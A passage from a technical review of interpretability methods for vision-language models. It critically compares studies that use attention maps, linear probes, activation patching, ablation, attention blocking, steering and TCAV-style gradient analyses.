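Each paper ranks a method of its own first or nearly first, and Shen reports the settings that gave GLIMPSE its best results. The two papers broadly agree on how plain attention compares with Grad-CAM, and neither of those is either author's own method. Plain attention was better at every level of deletion in all four sets of results, while Grad-CAM was ahead on insertion at 15% and 30%, though only barely in Shen's test.

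Both studies may have used weak versions of Grad-CAM. Shen took the gradients at the final layer, where image tokens have little or no remaining influence on the answer. Gong and colleagues report identical results for Grad-CAM and for CAM, an older method that uses no gradients, which raises doubts about how they ran the two methods.

Results for attention rollout, which multiplies weights across layers, differ between the papers. It was among the worst methods in Shen's test, but clearly better than plain attention at 30% in Gong and colleagues' test. Shen's model has 64 layers and theirs has 36, so the difference fits Shen's view that noise builds up with depth. However, the tests also used different datasets and ways of combining words.

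The Saliency-R1 map is more useful for explaining what plain attention lacks. It needs only the value vectors and the matrices in the formula for $c_p$, not gradients, and it discards negative contributions. On COCO captions, it lowered the deletion score at 30% from 74 to 50, slightly better than the 53 of AttnLRP, which requires a backward pass. AttnLRP did better on some other measures, including deletion at 30% on GranDf. Much of the weakness of attention maps thus seems to come from ignoring what the heads copy, which researchers can correct without gradients.

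### Predicting whether an answer is correct

*Where Reliability Lives* tested whether sharply focused attention means a reliable answer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, it averaged the attention weights over heads and answer tokens. It then measured the resulting map's entropy, which is low when a few patches hold most of the attention, and counted the separate regions among the most attended patches.

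Neither measure correlated with correctness. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of regions, and both 95% intervals lay within 0.05 of zero. Pooling may have hidden some relationships, because the set combined 1,000 POPE questions, 90 open-ended prompts and 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations. Focused attention may help with some kinds of question and make no difference to others. In the examples the team examined, about 22% of LLaVA's correct answers came with scattered attention, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

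POPE alone gives the same result, though, and also allows a comparison with probes on the same questions. The team scored each method by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For LLaVA-1.5 the results were:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of attended regions | 0.501 |
| Entropy of attention | 0.504 |
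| Probability of the emitted answer | 0.541 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.620 |
| Trained classifier on attention from all 32 layers | 0.725 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.784 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 |

Attention weights contain some information about correctness, but extracting it takes a trained classifier. That classifier received 18,432 weights per question, one for each of 576 patches at each of 32 layers. If the team split the 1,000 questions as it did for the hidden-state probes, it had only 600 to train a network with almost 19 million parameters in its first layer. More data, or weights from separate heads, might raise the score of 0.725.

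The score of 0.956 also needs scrutiny, because the paper does not explain how the best layer can reach it when a probe on the last layer reaches only 0.620. The paper recommends layer 31 as the starting point for probing LLaVA, and this is the last of the 32 layers, since the paper numbers them from 0.

A probe for correctness on yes/no questions may also rely partly on which answer the model gave. Suppose a model says "yes" to 480 of 500 questions about objects that are present and to 150 of 500 about objects that are absent. Of its 170 mistakes, 150 are "yes" answers. A detector that scores every "no" as more likely to be correct than every "yes" would have an AUROC of 0.65 without using the image. This is far below the probe's 0.956, but other shortcuts could add to it. Questions about some objects may be harder than others, and POPE asks several questions about each photograph, so a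 random split can put the same photograph in both training and test data. A probe trained only on the question and the model's answer would show how much these shortcuts contribute, but the paper does not include one.

The probe's advantage was smaller outside POPE. Across three models and four benchmarks, the probe outperformed the probability of the emitted answer in seven of twelve comparisons. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, the probability scored 0.892 and the probe 0.795. Even on POPE, PaliGemma's best single-layer probe reached only 0.738, and a probe that combined its last five layers 0.752. Hidden states still seem to predict mistakes better than attention does, but the gap of 0.23 on LLaVA's POPE answers is probably not typical.

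Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. This is compatible with the near-zero correlations, because a model can need the patches it attends to and still misinterpret them. In one example, PaliGemma attended sharply to a dog and wrongly answered that it was not wearing a collar. The team did not mask random patches for comparison, so some of the loss may come from covering nearly a third of the picture.

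### Different features for different errors

A single correctness score combines several kinds of failure. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separated them using questions that require outside knowledge, such as where a pictured insect is native. They trained probes for four decisions on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The first probe predicted whether the model recognised the pictured person, place or species. If it did not, a second predicted whether the cause was a degraded image or an unfamiliar subject. If the model recognised the subject, a third predicted whether its answer was correct. For wrong answers, a fourth predicted whether naming the subject in the question would fix the mistake.

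The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), multiplied by 100 and averaged over the models. A random score has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of positive examples, so the baseline differs between columns. All the probes are linear and run on the prompt before the model generates an answer.

| Probe input | Recognised? | Image or subject? | Correct answer? | Fixed by naming? |
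|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, last image token | 86.7 | 97.0 | 36.0 | 33.2 |
| Hidden state, last prompt token | 78.0 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 47.4 |
| Hidden states, last eight prompt tokens | 79.4 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Attention weights among the last prompt tokens | 79.4 | 66.6 | 50.5 | 44.9 |
| Attention weights and last eight states | 80.1 | 67.6 | 55.3 | 49.0 |
| Random baseline | 74.5 | 31.4 | 29.6 | 49.8 |

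The attention weights here run from each of the last eight prompt tokens to a window of four tokens. They do not measure attention to the image, yet they did as well as the eight hidden states on the two decisions about recognition, probably because heads compute their weights from hidden states and so the weights retain some of the same information. The hidden states were clearly better for predicting a correct answer. Adding attention weights to them gave the probe more ways to overfit and lowered the score from 62.7 to 55.3.

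The image-token probe could have scored 97.0 just by detecting image damage. Vo and colleagues created the degraded images with blur, noise, compression and downsampling, while the photographs of unfamiliar subjects were unaltered. In the last column, no linear probe did much better than random, and the image-token probe scored far below random, which Vo and colleagues do not explain.

### The structure of attention across layers

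Averaging attention or reducing it to one number can also hide differences between layers. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The model wrongly answered "Yes", but its total attention to the image was highest at the layer that produced the answer, so a lack of attention to the image cannot explain the mistake.

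They propose measuring how abruptly attention changes from one patch to the next. They arrange a head's weights in the grid of the image and apply a Laplacian filter, which in its usual form subtracts four times a patch's weight from the sum of its four neighbours' weights. The energy of a layer is the length of the filtered map, averaged over heads:

$$E^{\ell} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \left\lVert \Delta A^{\ell,k} \right\rVert$$

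where $H$ is the number of heads, $A^{\ell,k}$ the grid of weights and $\Delta$ the filter. If a single patch away from the edge holds a weight of 0.1 and the others hold none, the energy is about 0.45. Spreading the same 0.1 evenly over a 2-by-2 block lowers it to about 0.12. The measure still depends on the total, because doubling every weight doubles the energy.

The team then used the logit lens to read answers from intermediate layers, using only questions that the model had answered wrongly. The answer was right in 7.7% of cases at the layer with the most attention to the image, and in 43% at the layer with the lowest energy. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the correct answer appears briefly at the lowest-energy layer before later layers override it. But the questions have yes/no answers, so a layer whose output did not yet favor either one would be right about half the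 time by chance. The analysis also leaves out questions that the model answered correctly, so it does not show that energy can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

Better evidence comes from using energy to change the output. The team takes the logits at the highest-energy layer, where they believe the mistake begins to form, and subtracts a fraction of them from the final logits:

$$\tilde z = (1+a)\,z^{L} - a\,z^{\text{peak}}$$

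with $a$ usually set to 0.1. For image captions, they also add a small correction from the lowest-energy layer. They measured the results with CHAIR, which counts how many captions mention an object that is not in the picture and how many of the mentioned objects are not there. The average of these two percentages fell from 32.7 to 26.2 for LLaVA-1.5, while the captions stayed about the same length.

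Choosing layers by total attention to the image gave 30.4, and choosing them by entropy gave 28.8, so the structure of attention was a better guide than its total. But part of the gain did not depend on measuring attention, since always using layer 20 gave 29.0. The two-dimensional layout of the image tokens also mattered little, since a version that treated them as one long row scored 26.4.

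## Experiments that change the model's internal states

Researchers can change a hidden state or cut a connection between positions, let the model finish running, and compare its answer with the unaltered model's. This gives more direct evidence of what an answer depends on than probes and attention weights, which describe the model as it runs, or gradients, which estimate the effect of small changes without making them. But an altered model may work differently from an intact one.

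### Four interventions on one pair of photographs

Let $F = z_{\text{yellow}} - z_{\text{red}}$, and suppose that $F$ is 5 for the earlier photograph of the yellow taxi and −4 for its copy with a red taxi.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on both photographs and save the hidden states. They then run it on the yellow taxi again, but at one layer they replace the states at chosen positions with those from the red taxi. The later layers continue as usual. If $F$ falls from 5 to −1, the patch has produced two thirds of the effect of recolouring the taxi:

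$$\frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{yellow}}}{F_{\text{red}} - F_{\text{yellow}}} = \frac{-1 - 5}{-4 - 5} \approx 0.67$$

Replacing all the image tokens at the language model's input always gives an effect of 1, because the two runs differ nowhere else. So does replacing the last position's state after the last layer, because the logits depend only on that state. Replacements between these two points are more informative because they show which positions carry the difference between the runs at each layer. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients.

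Each replacement state comes from a real photograph, but its combination with the unchanged states can be unnatural. For example, the image tokens may represent a red taxi while the states for the question's words already contain information about a yellow one. If a patch has no effect, the model may not use the state, or later layers may outweigh it with information from positions the researchers left unchanged.

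Ablation removes a component, such as an attention head, by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many images. If $F$ falls from 5 to 2, the head mattered in that run. But later layers may never have received zeros from that head in training, so some of the fall may come from the disruption caused by unfamiliar input. If $F$ does not fall, other heads may have performed the same function.

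Steering adds a direction to a hidden state:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ might be the average state for yellow taxis minus the average state for red ones, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With a large enough $\alpha$, the model may answer "yellow" for a red taxi or even for a blank image. This would show that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the model normally uses it to carry information from the photograph.

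Attention blocking prevents one group of positions from attending to another. Researchers set the chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those weights zero and increases the rest. For example, if the last position gave a total weight of 0.1 to the tokens for a taxi, blocking them increases each of its other weights by about 11%. If the model's answer stays the same, the connection may have been unimportant, or the information may have arrived by another route.

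### From the image to the question and the answer

Attention blocking is the main evidence that image information reaches the answer through the question's words. In their LLaVA experiments, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used six types of question, with about 920 examples of each, and analysed only those the model answered correctly. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, general information about the scene moves from the image to the question's words in the first few layers. Blocking those words from attending to the image in these layers cut the answer's probability by about 60% on average, which would reduce a probability of 0.9 to 0.36. Information about the relevant objects moves to the words around layer 10, and blocking attention there cut the answer's probability by about 21% for four of the six question types.

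In the middle layers, preventing the last position from attending to the question cut the probability by up to 30%. Preventing it from attending to the image had little effect, though slightly more for open questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?"

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) tested longer answers in *What's in the Image?* by asking InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs with and without some of its attention blocked. A language model compared the objects in each pair of descriptions, and the researchers scored the match by F1. When the generated words could not attend to the image and had to rely on what the instruction's words had taken from it, the descriptions scored 0.4. Descriptions produced under mild blocking scored only about 0.8, mainly because the comparison was imprecise, so 0.4 is about half of the practical maximum.

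When Kaduri and colleagues instead prevented the instruction's words from attending to the image, the score was zero, even though the generated words could still attend to the image directly. The model no longer produced meaningful descriptions, perhaps because it had never processed an instruction without visual information during training. The score therefore does not show that the image tokens lacked information.

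They also varied the layer at which blocking began. The scores rose steeply as the starting layer moved from 20 to 40, and blocking only the layers after 40 had little effect. Most of the transfer that affected the scores had apparently taken place by layer 40.

Blocking a connection tests whether a model can perform a task without it, not whether the model normally uses it. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined blocking with activation patching, mainly in Qwen3-VL-4B. The model had to name an object, locate it in the picture, or give its position relative to another object. Each patching pair used the same question with two images that had different correct answers, and the model had answered both versions correctly.

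The team replaced the states of the question's words at every layer with those from a run on the other image, while the image tokens kept their original states. The answer then showed whether the model had relied on the question's words or the image tokens. The table compares these results with the change in accuracy when the team blocked a connection at all layers.

| Task and images | Answers that followed the replaced question states (%) | Image to last position blocked (points) | Image to question blocked (points) |
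|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, simple shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming, photographs | 3.3 | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relative position, simple shapes | 98.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relative position, photographs | 91.4 | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Position in picture, simple shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position in picture, photographs | 89.9 | +3.6 | −18.3 |

When the model named objects, its answers almost always followed the image tokens rather than the replaced question states. Yet blocking the direct connection from the image to the last position did not lower its accuracy. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model normally reads the object directly from the image tokens but can use the question's words when that connection is blocked.

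To test the backup route through the question tokens, one experiment replaced the image with random noise and inserted the question tokens' internal states from the original run. The model still named every simple shape and 81.9% of the objects in photographs. Those states therefore contained enough information to name most objects, even though the model had not relied on them when the image tokens were available.

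Image information may also have reached the last position through the special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation, which could explain the naming results. The team's two token groups left these tokens out, so neither replacing the question states nor blocking the direct connection would stop information that took this route. Salazar and colleagues mention the same route as a reason why blocking the question from the last position also had little effect.

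The prompt can also change the route. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the naming task then depended partly on the question's words. Three of the six question types in Zhang, Yadav and colleagues' study name two options, such as "wood or metal", which may help explain why they found so little direct transfer. Backup routes also make the blocking result from Abhinandan and colleagues harder to interpret, because Qwen3-VL-8B might normally use the direct connection but answer just as accurately when it is blocked.

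### Correct counts that barely affect the answer

Activation patching can also test whether information a probe finds affects the model's answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changed a familiar count. In one pair, an ostrich has two legs in the original image and three in the edited one, and the question is "How many legs does this animal have?"

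Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. It gave the same answer after the edit for 131 of those 138 images.

The team trained a probe at each layer to predict a count from 1 to 9 using the last prompt position. Each probe had hidden layers of 128 and 32 units. Their training data for this model came from 19,753 ordinary photographs on which the model had counted correctly.

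Zhou and colleagues then examined edited images for which the model had given the familiar count. In 49.8% of these cases, a probe assigned the true count a probability above 50% at an intermediate layer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share was 62.5%. They considered only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on held-out photographs.

These shares may overestimate how often the model represented the true count, because each case offered several chances and success at one layer was enough. A baseline would be the rate at which the probes favoured a third count that was neither shown nor familiar. The probes were also trained on photographs that the model counted correctly, so the number of objects always matched the model's answer. The probes may therefore have learned to detect a possible answer rather than the count in the image.

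To connect the probes with the model's output, the team measured how the edit changed both. Let $s$ be the probe's logit for the true count in the edited image minus its logit for the familiar count, and let $t$ be the same difference in the model's own logits. The two changes are

$$u = s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{normal}}, \qquad M = t_{\text{edited}} - t_{\text{normal}}$$

They used a regression to predict $M$ from $u$, allowing for differences between topics such as animals and flags. The slope is the increase in $M$, in logits, for each standard deviation of $u$. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, the slope was 0.123 when they averaged $u$ over layers 12 to 23 and 0.876 over layers 24 to 35. When they reworded the question, the slope for layers 24 to 35 was similar, at 0.909. The slope also rose in the later layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a 7-billion-parameter version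 of LLaVA-1.6, though the rise began at different depths.

Some increase in the later layers is inevitable because the probes there read states close to the one that determines the logits. The weak slope in the middle layers is more informative, but it does not explain why the information there is so weakly related to the answer.

One patching experiment ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the normal image, replaced the last prompt position's state at one layer with the state from the edited image, and measured how far the model's logits moved towards the true count. The average shift was 0.067 after layer 26. Layer 27's attention step raised it to 0.227, and the feed-forward step then left it nearly unchanged at 0.223.

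The largest shift came from replacing the state after the last layer, which moved the logits by 0.301, the whole average effect of the edit. This shift multiplies the odds of the true count over the familiar one by only 1.35. The last position accounted for about 22% of the effect after layer 26 and 74% after layer 27.

The jump therefore shows when most of the effect reached the last position, not when the model began to use the image. Before layer 27, the information may have been in the image tokens or the question's words. In the patching experiment, those positions still had their states from the normal image, so attention in later layers could bring in information from them that outweighed the inserted state. An informative state in the middle layers could have little effect in this test even if it normally contributed to the answer. The team did not patch other positions, and it ran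 the swaps in only one of the three models.

A coarser experiment also points to the middle layers. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the edited pairs raised its accuracy on them from 11.6% to 65.2%. The researchers then replaced the original model's layers with the fine-tuned ones, starting from the last. Accuracy improved most when they went from replacing the last 14 layers to replacing the last 20 (layer 16 onward). Replacing only middle layers raised accuracy to 24.3%. Combining layers from two models can produce unnatural internal states, so this experiment locates the problem only roughly.

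Zhou and colleagues also blurred images from twelve benchmarks in steps and looked for answers that never changed. On RePOPE, about half of the answers stayed the same up to the strongest blur, and 93.3% of these were correct, while accuracy on all the questions fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. They take this as evidence that benchmarks reward answers that are insensitive to visual detail. But a model that uses the sharp image and answers "no" whenever an image is unreadable would produce much the same result, because its original "no" answers would stay the same and most of them would be correct.

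### Weakly decodable states with strong effects

The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a 12-layer vision transformer, a network like the image encoder of a vision-language model but with no language model attached. They fine-tuned it to count between 1 and 10 black squares and rectangles, and it reached 100% test accuracy. It takes its answer from the CLS token, an extra position that gathers information from the image patches.

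One pair was an image with a square and a rectangle and a copy without the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's state in the early layers into the run on the one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected. Copying the square's state in the middle layers had the same effect, although the square was in both images. The square's state must have contained information about the rest of the image, yet linear probes on object patches recovered the total count poorly at those layers.

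In the final layers, probes on object patches were more than 90% accurate, but replacing those patches no longer changed the answer. Probe accuracy on the CLS token rose above 90% in the middle layers, but replacing the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still adding information to the CLS token in the middle layers, which could override the inserted state. The same may happen at the last prompt position in Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

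The network's design explains only part of the mismatch. The patches cannot affect the CLS token after the last attention step, but they lost their influence before that step.

Patching may have had strong effects even though the probes were weak partly because the two tests differed. The probes had to predict the exact total from states of 768 entries, with about 750 training images, while patching only had to change a 1 to a 2. A state could indicate that another shape is present without specifying the total, which would fit the results for larger counts. In one example, inserting the rectangle's state from a four-object image into a one-object run changed the answer to 2 rather than 4. Huang and Chang found similar patterns in 20 pairs, but all came from one small model and very simple pictures.

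### Steering that works without the image

An intervention can improve answers without making the model use the image. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. They reduced each question to two options, such as above and below, so chance accuracy was 50%. They trained linear probes at the position that produces the answer, and tested the model with the photograph and with a plain grey image.

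| Direction | Questions | Best probe (%) | Answers with photograph (%) | Answers with grey image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 518 | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above or below | 376 | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| Front or back | 153 | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

The model seems to represent vertical position but fail to use it. Adding the direction that separates "above" from "below" raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. A related method, which amplifies that direction according to the activity of selected neurons in layers 20 to 24, raised accuracy to 79% and left the left-right answers almost unchanged. The team tried different strengths on the evaluation questions themselves, so the best result may be somewhat inflated.

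However, the same amplification raised accuracy almost as much with the grey image (19 points) as with the photograph (21 points). Replacing the photograph had not affected the vertical answers before steering either. A photograph from a different question gave similar results to the grey image, so the unfamiliarity of a blank input does not explain the finding.

Liao and colleagues attribute the vertical answers to a non-visual tendency to answer "above". They estimate that the model answered correctly in 99% of cases where "above" was right but only 40% where "below" was right. These rates average about 70%, roughly the same as with the grey image. Always answering "above" would average 50%, so the question must also contain useful clues. A lamp, for instance, is more likely to be above a table than below it. Amplifying such clues could raise accuracy without any visual information.

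The grey-image test applies to the model's answers, not to the probe. The probe's 94% accuracy could come from the same clues in the question or from visual information that the model does not use. Training a probe on states from runs with the grey image would help distinguish these explanations.

Accuracy on the front-back questions was well below chance with the photograph and closer to 50% without it. The team concludes that the model detects a visual cue and interprets it in reverse. In Qwen3-VL-8B, rotating the hidden state within a chosen plane raised accuracy from 21% to 77%, about what reversing every answer would give.

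This reversal affects only some questions about depth. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 99.5% of questions about objects in front of or behind one another, and its accuracy fell to about 50% when the team removed or swapped the image. The problem therefore seems to concern the camera's point of view more than depth itself, although replacing "front" and "back" with "closer" and "farther" did not solve it.

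### Influential tokens outside the named object

Patching can also show whether the image tokens that affect the answer are the ones that cover the object. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested this in image encoders. They corrupted an image, restored the state of one patch at one layer from the run on the clean image, and measured how much of the lost score returned. For CLIP, the score was the similarity between the image and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt".

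Across 100 examples, the correlation between a patch's influence and its overlap with the box around the named object was only 0.062. For six larger vision-language models, tested with two kinds of corruption, the correlations ranged from −0.022 to 0.091. Several of the most influential patches in CLIP did not overlap the object's box.

The correlations probably exaggerate the mismatch. Kumar S and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the area shared by the patch and the box by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches would have an overlap of only 0.05. In one of their main examples, a patch that restored 72% of the score had an overlap of 0.049, so it could have been on the object. The patches with no overlap are better evidence of a mismatch, and they fit the earlier finding that background patches can carry information about objects elsewhere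 in the image.

This weakens tests that score attribution maps by how well they match object boxes, including the pointing test in which EAGLE did best. A map that correctly marks an influential patch of road would score lower.

### False alarms about construction hazards

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, applied probes, patching, ablation and steering to the problem of deciding whether an excavator might strike a worker. Zhou made 355 pairs of images by pasting the same worker into a scene once near an excavator and once far from it, then prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B to label the images "HAZARD" or "SAFE".

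Qwen misclassified 74% of the far scenes as hazardous, and InternVL misclassified all of them. Yet linear probes distinguished near from far scenes with ROC-AUCs of 0.82 in Qwen and 0.91 in InternVL, compared with 0.68 and 0.63 for the models' own scores. Both images in each pair were in the same data split, so the probes could not succeed by recognising a background from training.

To find the cause of the false alarms, Zhou subtracted the logit for "SAFE" from the logit for "HAZARD" in three versions of each scene and compared the differences. A positive difference means "HAZARD" is more probable than "SAFE".

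| Scene | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Excavator, no worker | −0.79 | 4.77 |
| Worker far away | 0.69 | 8.03 |
| Worker nearby | 1.31 | 9.06 |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as moving the worker close to the excavator did. For InternVL, the ratio was 3.2. The excavator and the prompt were enough to make InternVL answer "HAZARD" without a worker. The models responded to the worker's position, but too weakly to change most answers.

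Zhou then looked for components that caused Qwen's false alarms. Swapping the last position's states between near and far scenes at layer 26 fully reversed the difference between their scores, so that position carried the whole effect of distance by that layer. Removing eight attention heads that responded to distance reduced the score difference by about 11% but did not reduce the false alarms. Across 101 tests, removing individual neurons changed the share of far scenes correctly classified as safe by at most about five percentage points.

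Steering also failed. A linear probe distinguished false alarms from correctly classified far scenes with a ROC-AUC of 0.795, but steering the states away from the direction associated with false alarms changed the share of far scenes classified as safe by only 0.3 points. Zhou notes that backup routes could explain some of these failures. A bias spread across many components could also explain some of them.

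In one partly successful intervention, Zhou steered Qwen away from "HAZARD" only when the distance probe indicated that the worker was far. The share of far scenes classified as safe rose from 22% to 58%, while the share of near scenes classified as hazardous fell from 86% to 78%. If Zhou had instead changed the decision threshold to reach the same 78% for near scenes, only 36% of far scenes would have been classified as safe. However, the improvement depends on the external probe, and the probe alone had a higher balanced accuracy (75%) than the steered model (68%). The same method changed none of InternVL's answers.

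The false alarms also occurred in unedited photographs, where Qwen classified only 8 of 70 safe scenes correctly. But the distance probe performed close to chance on these photographs and 70 hazardous ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.52. It may have learned features of the edited images, such as distant workers standing closer to the edge of the picture. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the models overreact to a worker and an excavator appearing together, but weaker evidence that they represent the distance between the two in ordinary photographs.

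## Using probes and gradients in the same study

In Zhou's construction experiments, steering along a direction that a linear probe had found hardly changed the model's answers. Researchers can use a gradient to anticipate such a failure, because it estimates how much the output responds to a small step in any direction, including a probe's. Some studies multiply the gradient by the probe's direction, while others apply the two methods separately or use gradients to build the probe or the steering direction.

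### From a probe's direction to its effect on the output

A linear probe for yellow against red computes a score $w \cdot h + b$, so $w$ is the direction in hidden-state space along which its score rises fastest. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target $F = z_{\text{yellow}} - z_{\text{red}}$ at the same hidden state. For a small step of size $\varepsilon$ along $w$,

$$F(h + \varepsilon w) \approx F(h) + \varepsilon\, g \cdot w$$

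Suppose the hidden state has two entries and the probe reads the colour from the first, so $w = (1, 0)$. If $g = (0, 3)$, as in the earlier example, then $g \cdot w = 0$, and a small step along the probe's direction does not affect the answer. If $g = (2, 3)$, then $g \cdot w = 2$, and a step of 0.1 raises the logit difference by about 0.2. The probe's accuracy is the same in both cases.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced this calculation for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, they collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, and train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The classifier's weight vector, which they call a concept activation vector, points towards the striped examples. They then calculate $g \cdot w$ for each zebra photograph,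 with the zebra logit as the target. The TCAV score is the share of these photographs with a positive value.

A score near 0.5 suggests that stripes have no consistent influence, while a score near 0 means that moving towards them consistently lowers the zebra logit. Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if neither represents a concept. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep the result only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. The score depends on the sign of each effect but not its size, so a tiny but consistent effect can pass this test with a score of 1.

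"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers from pictures with captions written on them. The share of wrong captions varied between networks, so the captions were more useful to some networks than to others. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions gave an estimate of how much it relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely followed this estimate. Fifty people were shown gradient maps, including maps from Integrated Gradients, and asked whether the caption or the picture mattered more to the network. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

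The size of $g \cdot w$ means little on its own, because doubling the length of $w$ doubles it. Scaling $w$ to length 1 removes this dependence, and random directions provide a baseline. In a state with 4,096 entries, a random direction of length 1 typically gives a value of about $\lVert g \rVert / 64$ in size, where $\lVert g \rVert$ is the gradient's length. A probe direction whose value is no larger than this has no special influence on the output near that state.

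### Why a good direction for reading may be poor for steering

A classifier's weights also compensate for variation unrelated to the property. Suppose the hidden state for a taxi is

$$h = (c + n,\; n)$$

where $c$ is 1 for yellow and −1 for red, and $n$ depends on the lighting. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the lighting and leaves the colour, so $w = (1, -1)$. But changing the taxi from red to yellow changes only the first entry. The difference between the average yellow and red states is $\Delta\mu = (2, 0)$.

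Using $w$ in place of $\Delta\mu$ can indicate an effect of colour where there is none, or miss a real one. If $g = (0, 3)$, the output depends only on the lighting, yet $g \cdot w = -3$ suggests that yellow lowers the score for "yellow". If $g = (1, 1)$, the colour affects the output, since $g \cdot \Delta\mu = 2$, but $g \cdot w = 0$.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found similar errors in image classifiers. They used computer-generated birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a type of wing. The other parts varied at random, so a network had to use the defining part. When the concept direction was the difference of averages, TCAV scores showed the strongest possible dependence on these parts in all three networks. Directions from trained linear classifiers understated this dependence in two of the networks, and for one wing type the estimated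 effect had the wrong sign.

The choice of direction also mattered when the researchers fine-tuned networks to ignore a misleading cue by penalising the square of $g \cdot w$. They had added timestamps to some photographs of melanomas, and a VGG16 network learned to use the timestamps as a shortcut. Before the correction, 62% of the relevance in its attribution maps fell on the timestamp. Correcting with the best classifier-based direction reduced this to 54%, and correcting with the difference of averages reduced it to 26%. Classifier weights were still better for detecting whether a concept was present, as expected from their training.

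Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between these two extremes in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Leaving out the scaling to length 1, the directions are

$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the states vary within each class and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for that variation, as a good classifier does, while a very large one gives the direction of $\Delta\mu$. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

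For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe in every model used a smaller $\lambda$ than the best steering direction. The best probes had a ROC-AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for $\Delta\mu$. But for truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with $\Delta\mu$. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as $\Delta\mu$, and a direction between them steered 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering.

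Side effects also matter when choosing a direction. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) reports that adding a probe's direction directly to a hidden state can raise the probability of the target concept but disturb unrelated ones, especially if the probe has also learned other concepts.

A single direction is not always enough. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) study models that control robots, where the same change in an action can have different results depending on the robot's position. They therefore let the steering direction vary with the state and the probe's direction vary with the action under consideration.

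### Building a probe from the model's own gradients

*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients as the probe's weights instead of comparing the two afterwards. The method, DaP, builds on the fact that a vision-language model already classifies images when it chooses the next word of an answer.

The method first fixes a question, such as "Which word best describes the color of the taxi?" With the question fixed, the hidden state that produces the answer depends only on the image tokens. Let $f(V)$ be this state for image tokens $V$, and let $\hat v$ be the average of the tokens that cover the object. The next step replaces the language model with a linear approximation around a real image:

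$$f(V') \approx f(V) + J_V(\hat v' - \hat v)$$

Here $J_V$ is the Jacobian of $f$ with respect to $\hat v$. This step assumes that the background does not affect the answer and that the object's tokens contribute equally.

Because $J_V$ differs between images, the researchers average it over several, along with $\hat v$. They call the averages $J$ and $\hat v_0$. Finally, they read the result through the output matrix, whose row for word $t$ is $e_t$. The score for that word is

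$$s_t = e_t \cdot J(\hat v - \hat v_0)$$

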